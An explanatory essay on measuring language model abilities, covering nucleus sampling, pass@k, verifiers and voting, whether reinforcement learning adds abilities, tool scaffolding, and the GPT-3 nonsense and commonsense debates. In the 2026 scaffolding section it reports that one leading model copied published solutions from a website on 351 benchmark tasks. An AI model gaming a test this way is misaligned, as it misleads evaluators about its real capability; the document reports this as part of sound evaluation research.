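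Sampling at temperature 1 has the opposite problem. It sometimes draws senseless tokens, because the tiny probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. If the chance of drawing a senseless token were 1% at each step, about 63% of 100-token passages would contain at least one, and the model would continue from it. One such passage, about stranded whales, mentioned the migration of something called an "umidauda".

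Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, removes these unlikely tokens. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities and samples from the set. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, and thousands of others share the last 5%. With p = 0.95, the program keeps only those three and rescales them to about 53%, 32% and 16%. It keeps many more tokens when many continuations are reasonable. Nucleus sampling scored best on a measure that combined human ratings with the variety of the text. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved that removing unlikely tokens can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text.

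Someone who saw only GPT-2's greedy output would have concluded that it could rarely write two paragraphs without getting stuck. This matters less for tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output.

### What a hundred tries can find

Sampling also lets a tester try the same question many times. Programming problems suit this well because software can mark the answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code and called the result Codex. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that they wrote themselves so that the solutions would not already be online. Each problem had an average of 7.7 tests, and an answer counted as correct if it passed all of them.

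They reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A tester who drew one answer would see a failure 98% of the time.

In practice p is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, counted the c correct ones and calculated

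pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of k-answer groups that contain no correct answer. For example, if one of five answers is correct, six of the ten pairs miss it, and pass@2 is 40%. Putting the measured success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 36%. Estimates made this way are too low on average. Chen and colleagues used 200 answers per problem and averaged the results over the problems.

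The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with 100 (the paper's abstract gives 70.2% for 100). A 300-million-parameter version solved 36.3% with 100 tries, more than the model 40 times larger solved with one. But GPT models without the extra training on code stayed near 0% even with 100 tries, so repeated sampling did not make up for the lack of that training.

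Codex's chance of solving a problem in one try varied widely. For three problems that the paper prints, it was 90%, 17% and 0.5%. If it had been 28.8% on every problem, 100 tries would have solved practically all of them. At 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in ten tries and about 39% in 100. A low score with one try can therefore reflect many problems that a model solves rarely, as well as others that it may never solve.

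The best temperature also depends on the number of tries. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, it was 0.2 for one try and 0.8 for 100, since many tries help more when the answers differ. A tester who used the best one-try temperature for 100 tries would underestimate what the model could do.

### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k assumes that something can recognise the correct answer. A user who gets 100 programs and can't tell which one works has gained little. (Whether one success in many tries even counts as an ability is a separate question.)

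One remedy is best-of-n ranking, in which a program draws n answers, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues tested this on Codex-S, a version of Codex they had trained further on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one answer, and 44.5% when they drew 100 answers and chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 77.5% of the problems, so this ranking achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Ranking by total log-probability could be slightly worse than picking at random, probably because longer programs have lower totals even when they are correct.

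Running the code works much better. Each problem in the programming benchmark APPS comes with three example inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex and discarded those that failed the examples. A program picked from the rest solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% without the filter. At least one of the 1,000 programs was correct for 25.0% of these problems, so filtering yielded a correct answer for about nine in ten of the problems that Codex had solved at least once.

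In 2022, DeepMind used the same approach on a much larger scale for AlphaCode. The system generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded about 99% of them because they failed the example tests. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved on other inputs and submitted at most ten. In ten programming contests, its average rank was in the top 54.3%, around the level of the median competitor.

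For math word problems, which have no code to run, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They drew 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem and kept the one the verifier rated highest. With this help, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without it. But a verifier makes mistakes, and a larger set of solutions is more likely to include a wrong one that it rates highly. Accuracy began to fall beyond about 400 solutions per problem.

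Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several chains of thought from a model and takes the most common final answer, so it needs no second model. With 40 samples, it raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works when the wrong answers vary. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. But if it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, a vote over 101 samples is right only about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

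Voting has also helped on harder problems, though less. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the open base model Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, a high school math competition. The table compares Qwen's results with those for Codex.

| Model and test | How one answer was chosen | Answers drawn | Single answer (%) | Chosen answer (%) | At least one correct (%) |
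|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, HumanEval | Average log-probability | 100 | 37.7 | 44.5 | 77.5 |
| Codex, introductory APPS | Three example tests | 1,000 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME | Majority vote | 16 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as o1 also relies on repeated sampling. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether this gives the model new abilities or mainly raises the chance of answers the base model could already produce.

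Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training with up to 1,024 tries per problem. These are some of their scores for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
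| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The trained model was far ahead when each model had one try, but the base model matched or beat it in almost every comparison when each had 256. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes correct answers more frequent but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and often reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

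With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for five of six in AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for most of the result, though the hand-checked sample was small.

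The gains might be limited because the training relies on the model producing correct answers to reinforce. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per problem in their own training runs. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, at least one of the eight will be right about 15% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, that falls to less than 0.1%, so the training almost never has a correct answer to reinforce. Imitating a stronger model doesn't have this limit, since the stronger model supplies the solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way beat its base model at every number of tries they tested.

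*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with greedy decoding but right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries, and 23.5% of its individual tries were correct. In this case greedy decoding had hidden the ability, although the paper also found that longer training can add modest improvements of its own.

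### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more likely, a better sampling method might do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises each complete answer's probability to a power, usually four, and rescales the results.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which adjusts one token at a time. In the earlier example, AB had a probability of 40%, and BA and BB had 30% each. A temperature of 1/4 raises the chance of starting with B from 60% to 84%, which leaves AB with 16%. Power sampling compares whole answers and raises AB to 61%. It therefore favours a first step that leads to one very likely solution over a step that leads to many solutions that are each less likely.

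A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the method. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, with a probability that depends on how likely the model finds each one. The program repeats this many times, generating nearly nine times as many tokens as usual, but it never checks whether an answer is correct. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent:

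| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning with no change to the model's weights. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%, so much of the improvement came from a setting anyone could change. The HumanEval comparison is less fair to reinforcement learning, because the model trained with it had seen only mathematics during that training. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), improved the method by rewriting from points where the model was most uncertain about the next token.

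Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results with power sampling. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18 to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models. Part of the difference arises because their baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some of the benefit of a low temperature. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. It also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, much as searching for likely text had done with GPT-2.

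### The replies to Yue

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is bad. They counted a correct answer only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 tries.

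This seriously challenges the claim that the base model can do everything the trained one can, but it isn't decisive. The judge was a small model whose verdicts were sometimes inconsistent, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each answer and checked some difficult cases by hand. The trained model's advantage was also less clear on easier tests and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

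Zhang and colleagues looked for particular words that improve a model's answers. Their trained model nearly always began with "Alright", so they made the base model begin with it too. The share of correct answers on AIME rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so the extra solutions had to come from the base model. The size of the effect is uncertain, since "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs.

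They then let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4% of the time. The base model wrote the rest. This combination scored 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed a small number of important choices, but that doesn't mean the base model would have made those choices on its own. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, more than halved its score.

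At 256 tries, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore useful in a way that its own pass@256 score didn't reflect, though the combination's lead over the base model could still be due to chance.

### Can the training produce a new strategy?

Ordinary mathematics tests are a poor way to answer this question, because nobody knows exactly what a base model was trained on. Several researchers have therefore used artificial problems, with conflicting results. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved the skills a model was trained on, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained in stages learned to solve every problem in a family designed to require a new strategy.

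Combining known skills may be easier than inventing a strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with forms of expression they had not practised. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that already had the separate skills made no progress with reinforcement learning unless it had first seen examples of two-part problems. With those examples, it learned to solve problems with three to five parts.

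For mathematics, the evidence favours a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' view. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from getting the model to do more often what the base model could already do occasionally, but the stronger claim that reinforcement learning never adds an ability looks wrong. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the leading developers' much larger models and longer training runs.

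## What did tools and surrounding programs add to the same model?

In most of the experiments so far, a model read a prompt and wrote an answer with no outside help. In 2021 and 2022, researchers began connecting models to search engines, calculators and robots. The program that connects them, called scaffolding, gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns.

A language model can't search the web by itself, but it can write a command such as "Search[Milhouse]", which a surrounding program recognises and runs. The program adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another command. This repeats until the model writes a command that ends the task or reaches a limit on steps.

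Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave a model access to Wikipedia with three commands: Search, Lookup and Finish. One of the examples they wrote for the prompt asks whom Matt Groening named the Simpsons character Milhouse after. It goes like this:

1. Search[Milhouse] returns the start of the article, which names the voice actor but doesn't explain the character's name.
2. Lookup[named after] returns a later sentence, which traces the name to President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous.
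3. Finish[Richard Nixon] ends the task.

### Training a model to use tools

The first of these systems relied on fine-tuning. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser to answer questions. They wrote that a base model could not use it because it would not know the format of valid commands.

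On TriviaQA's factual questions, GPT-3 scored 58.7% without browsing and 69.5% when it also received WebGPT's answer. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same 256 questions in both cases, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that browsing helped. But WebGPT had also learned to browse from examples, so the gain doesn't show what an unchanged GPT-3 could have done with a browser. The 58.7% baseline also looks low, since Brown and colleagues reported 71.2% for GPT-3 with examples in the prompt and no browsing, though perhaps on different questions.

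In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) described a system that sends each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database. In their arithmetic tests, a 7-billion-parameter model picked out the numbers and the operation, and a calculator worked out the answer. They left the model's weights unchanged but trained ten artificial tokens placed at the start of every prompt. After training on single-digit sums, the system got every addition right, even with nine-digit numbers. GPT-3 had got 9.3% of five-digit additions right without a calculator, but it is a different model, and Karpas and colleagues give no score for their own model without one.

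They also tried ten ordinary examples in the prompt instead of the trained tokens. The system still added nine-digit numbers perfectly when they were written as digits. When they were written in words, accuracy was 93% for three-digit numbers, 17% for seven-digit numbers and zero for nine-digit numbers. The calculator made no mistakes, so these failures came from the model turning words into the wrong numbers. With the trained tokens, accuracy stayed at 95% or higher.

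### A robot with an unchanged planner

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used PaLM to plan for a kitchen robot in a system called SayCan. They trained the robot's skills but left PaLM unchanged. Each skill had a short description, such as "find a sponge". Before each step, the system scored every skill:

score(skill) = p(description | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | what the robot sees)

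PaLM estimated how likely each step was to come next, and a separately trained model estimated the step's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has spilled a drink. PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 50% and "find a sponge" 30%. No sponge is in view, so their chances of success are 10% and 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The system then adds that step to the prompt and repeats the process until the most likely next step is "done".

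SayCan chose a suitable plan for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and carried out 74% of them. Without the estimates of whether each action would succeed, PaLM's plans were suitable for 67%. Two simpler methods that didn't use a language model for planning completed 0% and 9% of the tasks. PaLM had no training on this robot, so it must already have contained a good deal of information about the order of steps in household tasks.

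### Searching and acting with only a prompt

Yao and colleagues also left PaLM unchanged. Their method, ReAct, has the model write a short "thought", such as a note on what to search for next, before some or all of its commands. A thought has no effect outside the model, but it stays in the prompt and can guide later steps.

With six worked examples in its prompt, PaLM could use the search commands to answer HotpotQA questions, which require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. text-davinci-002, which had no fine-tuning for browsing, did slightly better. These commands were simpler than WebGPT's, but the result suggests that a model can learn the format of a tool's commands from a prompt.

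Access to a tool didn't always improve the score. PaLM got 29.4% of HotpotQA right with a chain of thought and 27.4% with ReAct. Yao and colleagues read 50 of the wrong answers from each method. Invented facts caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Of the ReAct failures, 23% came from searches that found nothing useful and 47% from bad reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated the same steps. The researchers suspected that greedy decoding caused the loops. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from using ReAct first and falling back on a majority vote among 21 chains of thought if ReAct found no answer. The vote alone scored 33.4%.

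ReAct helped more on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and uses household objects. A model can't play without a loop, so Yao and colleagues compared commands alone with commands plus thoughts. With the best of six prompts for each method, PaLM completed 45% of the games without thoughts and 71% with them. With the worst ReAct prompt it completed 48%, so the choice of examples mattered almost as much as the thoughts.

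*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes ReAct's success to close similarity between the examples and the test tasks, and finds that small changes to the examples can spoil its performance. The ALFWorld prompts did contain examples of the same type of task as the test. If the criticism is right, the 71% is weaker evidence that PaLM could plan, although PaLM still had to adapt the examples to new rooms and objects.

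### Letting Python do the arithmetic

In *PAL* (Program-aided Language Models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted a version of Codex to answer word problems by writing short programs. One problem asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores these numbers under names such as "bagel_cost", multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23. Python runs the program once, after Codex has finished writing it, and returns 8. The result doesn't go back to Codex, so Codex can't use it to correct a mistake.

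These are some of the scores from the two studies that gave an unchanged model a tool and also tested it without one, in per cent:

| Test | Model and tool | Answer only | Written steps | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PaLM, Wikipedia | 28.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | PaLM, Wikipedia | 57.1 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K | Codex, Python | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | Codex, Python | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
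| Counting objects in a list | Codex, Python | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. They compared 25 of Codex's written solutions to the new questions with its solutions to the originals, and the reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases. Codex often set up the right calculation but made an arithmetic error.

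Writing code was not enough by itself. Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K when it wrote similar code but had to give the answer without running it. Whether the tool helped also depended on the model. Ordinary written steps worked better than Python with text-davinci-001, an earlier GPT-3 model that was weaker at code.

On GSM8K, repeated sampling provided much of the same benefit as Python. With a majority vote over 40 answers, Codex scored 78.0% with written steps and 80.4% with Python, so Python's advantage fell from 6.4 points to 2.4.

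### Whose ability is it?

Codex with Python solved 61.2% of GSM-Hard, which shows that Codex can turn many word problems into correct calculations, which Python can't do by itself. It doesn't show that Codex can do arithmetic with seven-digit numbers, because Python did the arithmetic. Codex mostly had the ability to solve these problems if that includes using the tools an engineer would normally use, but mostly lacked it if the model has to work without help.

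Researchers can estimate the model's contribution by keeping the tools the same and changing the model. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller Google model, the same robot completed 61% of the tasks instead of 74%. The model's contribution is harder to estimate when it can search the web, because a web page may contain the whole answer. A correct answer is then evidence that the model can find and read information, but not that it knew the fact.

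If a model and a tool together can help someone cause harm, a risk assessor may not need to determine which of them did the calculation. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can connect it to Python, which is free. It is more useful to compare what a person can do with the tools alone to what they can do with the tools and the model.

Tools also let a model cause harm directly. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, so Nakano and colleagues judged the risk very low. But they argued that developers should have stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training.

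*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model with several scaffolds when the aim is to judge the model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system when the aim is to judge a finished product. Assessing risk is harder than either, because someone may later build a better scaffold than any the assessors tried.

### How much scaffolding matters in 2026

Developers now train models to use tools, and agents run the same basic loop for many more steps. A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and uses the error messages to try again. METR, which tests AI models, said in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the tasks in its original measurements took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build new tasks because models were improving so quickly.

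Several 2026 papers compare the same model in different scaffolds, which many of them call harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 642 software tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five commercial models on questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from other studies.

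| Source | Model | Test | Gap between best and worst scaffold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | All 642 software tasks | 0.9 |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | All 642 software tasks | 1.7 |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | All 642 software tasks | 7.5 |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | The 51 hardest | 21.6 |
| Starace | GPT-5.5 | GAIA, Level 2 | 6 |
| Starace | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA, Level 2 | 17 |
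| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, Level 2 | 14 or 28 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Original SWE-bench Pro | 9.5 |

The models with the smallest gaps solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also varied less than Inkling on the hardest tasks, so limited room for improvement probably doesn't fully explain the small gaps.

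Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolding. GPT-5.5 fits the prediction, but at Level 2 Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from scaffolds with a separate planning stage than the smaller Claude models did. A software fault stopped many of the Opus runs with those scaffolds, so its gain is 14 points if those runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out.

Both figures may overstate the effect of planning. The simplest scaffold, a version of ReAct, had different web tools from the other two. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a planning stage may partly make up for that.

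Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. But extra access can also raise a score by letting a model look up answers. While repairing this benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from a website on 351 tasks. With the site blocked, the model still solved only 237 of them. Copying may have played no part in Opus 4.5's gain, but a tester should check what a scaffold lets a model look up before crediting the model with a higher score.

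Small tests can also make scaffolding look more important than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a 26.7-point gap for GPT-4o across four scaffolds, but the test had only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks. Chance variation between runs was about half as large as the gap.

Choosing a better model often matters more than improving the program around it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 in one simple coding scaffold raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%. Moving Opus 4.5 to a more elaborate scaffold raised it only to 77.6%, and Anthropic's own set-up reached 80.9%.

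Even so, the scaffold can change which model appears best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured the agreement between rankings of the same models under different scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model uses without changing its success rate much. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one of Dan and colleagues' scaffolds and 1.3 million in another, with success rates of 97.5% and 96.0%. A tester with a fixed token budget could therefore make about twice as many attempts with the second scaffold.

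## Can failed tests show that a model lacks an ability?

In the summer of 2020, GPT-3 users argued about whether wrong answers prove anything about the model, even after a tester has tried several wordings, examples and settings.

The argument started with nonsense questions that Kevin Lacker put to GPT-3 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 answered two. When he asked how to "sporgle a morgle", it answered that you use a sporgle. It also named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense or say "I don't know".

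The prompt did little to encourage either. Its five examples, which came from OpenAI's default prompt, were all sensible questions with confident answers. The post acknowledged this and linked to a prompt by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI that helped the model handle nonsense better.

### "Yo be real"

Cammarata's prompt introduced a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. It included two examples of nonsense questions. Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) tested a longer version on 51 questions at a temperature of zero. GPT-3 gave the "yo be real" reply to 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and treated 29 of the 36 sensible ones as sensible. Most of its mistakes were on questions nobody could be expected to answer, such as the password to Larry Page's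 email.

Sabeti also looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its first token when asked, with Cammarata's prompt, how many bonks are in a quoit. The token "yo" had a probability of 36%, and "A" had 17.5%. When Sabeti typed the "A" by hand, GPT-3 went on to say that a quoit has two bonks. Both replies were likely, but the prompt had made the sensible one more likely.

The score of 29 out of 36 is a little generous. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because every "How" question in the prompt was nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible ones and counted the second attempt. The score also leaves out eight sensible questions that Sabeti wrote to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?"

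The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that prompts like this separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. In June 2022, Davis (2022) tested a newer version of the instruction, adding three examples and a third possible reply, "I don't know". GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" to some meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it attempted an answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis judged it better than chance but "certainly not reliable", and noted that the sample was very small.

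The version that Davis tested came from *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong replying to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter had taken GPT-3's earnest answers to nonsense questions as evidence that it didn't understand the concepts involved. A commenter objected that the instruction makes the task much easier because it warns the model to expect nonsense. The commenter guessed that the warning might raise a model's estimate of the chance that a question is nonsense from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3.

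To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a model that initially puts the chance at 1 in 3 needs evidence that is eight times as likely if the question is nonsense as if it is sensible. A model that initially puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely. An odd pairing of words might be eight times as likely in a nonsense question, so the first model could reject a question without really understanding it. That would also explain why GPT-3 rejected sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii.

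So GPT-3's answers to the new prompt refuted the claim that it couldn't tell nonsense from sense at all. They were much weaker evidence that it understood the questions, and it still needed a warning to notice nonsense. Another commenter reported that ChatGPT, released later in 2022, handled such questions without the warning.

### Presence and absence

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had been experimenting with GPT-3 since June 2020, concluded that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A failure might come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or unsuitable sampling settings. Gwern therefore argued that critics should ask whether any prompt works, not whether a given one does. Gwern compared this to giving a child an IQ test. A frightened or bored child can easily fail, but it is hard to get a top score by accident.

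The argument depends on a difference between two kinds of statement:

- **The model can do the task:** at least one prompt works.
- **The model cannot do the task:** every prompt fails.

One success proves that a model has an ability, as long as it wasn't luck or some other false sign of ability. To prove by testing that a model lacks an ability, someone would have to try every prompt. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the number of different prompts that would fill GPT-3's 2,048-token context window has more than 9,600 digits.

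The first statement needs a restriction, because otherwise it is true of almost every task. A prompt that contains the answer will usually work, so only prompts that require the model to do the task itself should count.

Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about software, that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. One failed test is enough to show that a program has a bug, just as, in Gwern's argument, one success is enough to show that a model has an ability.

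Dijkstra's solution was to prove programs correct by reasoning about them instead of running them. Researchers can sometimes do something similar for language models. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałȩga (2026) study which transformers can work out whether a string of digits has an odd or even number of 1s. They note that the known designs need at least two layers, and present a new design. A proof that no network of a certain kind can do a task would cover every prompt. But a proof that some network can do it doesn't show whether a particular trained model has the right weights.

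### The 157 tests

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They reported major problems in every domain of reasoning they tested. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them.

The full results are in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Each prompt began a short story or description for GPT-3 to continue. Summers-Stay ran nine prompts only at a temperature of zero, and the other 74 at both zero and 0.7, a more random setting. Of the 157 continuations, Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

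They also called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and first tried them in the game AI Dungeon. They dropped every prompt that the game handled well and kept no record of how many there were. If they had started with 800 prompts and the game had handled 720 well, the published list would contain only the other 80, and readers couldn't tell that the original success rate was 90%.

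Gwern objected to the use of AI Dungeon as well. Its developers had fine-tuned the model on adventure stories, and players couldn't control all the settings or see the full prompt, so a failure in the game was poor evidence about GPT-3. GPT-3 itself then handled nearly half of the selected tests. Gwern also complained that critics tended to use the first prompt and settings that came to mind.

One of the best-known prompts shows how framing could matter. In it, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniff it but can't smell anything because you have a bad cold, and drink it because you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis took this as a sign that GPT-3 assumed grape juice was poisonous. They may be right, but the sniffing and the cold make the passage read like a story about poison, and a human writer might well have continued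 it the same way. A commenter on Hacker News, an online forum, pointed out that people asked to continue a text wouldn't always answer the question in it either.

The sampling settings seem to have mattered a great deal. In June 2022, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 of the examples on the newer text-davinci-002. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, which they called only a slight improvement. But they used only a temperature of 0.7, whereas more than half of the 2020 tests had used zero. These are the results for the first 21 different prompts in the published lists that were tested at both settings in 2020 and again in 2022:

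| Model | Temperature | Successes out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0.7 | 2 |
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | 0.7 | 8 |

On these prompts, the newer model did much better at a similar setting, but this was hard to see in the 2020 totals, which combined two very different sets of results. The sample is small, and the more random continuations often began well and then went off topic, which Marcus and Davis counted against them. Still, in 2020 GPT-3 succeeded on 15 of the 21 prompts in at least one of the two settings, and that is the relevant number if one success is enough to show an ability.

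Enthusiasts were also biased. The LessWrong post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warned that people could easily retry until they got a good answer, share it and forget the rest. A commenter replied that bad prompts and sampling settings were a larger source of bias.

Retesting can also be selective. The blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the 2020 failures on the newer GPT-3, which got four right. Davis and Marcus replied that someone who retests only old failures can find improvement but not decline. In one of their examples, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but text-davinci-002 answered five.

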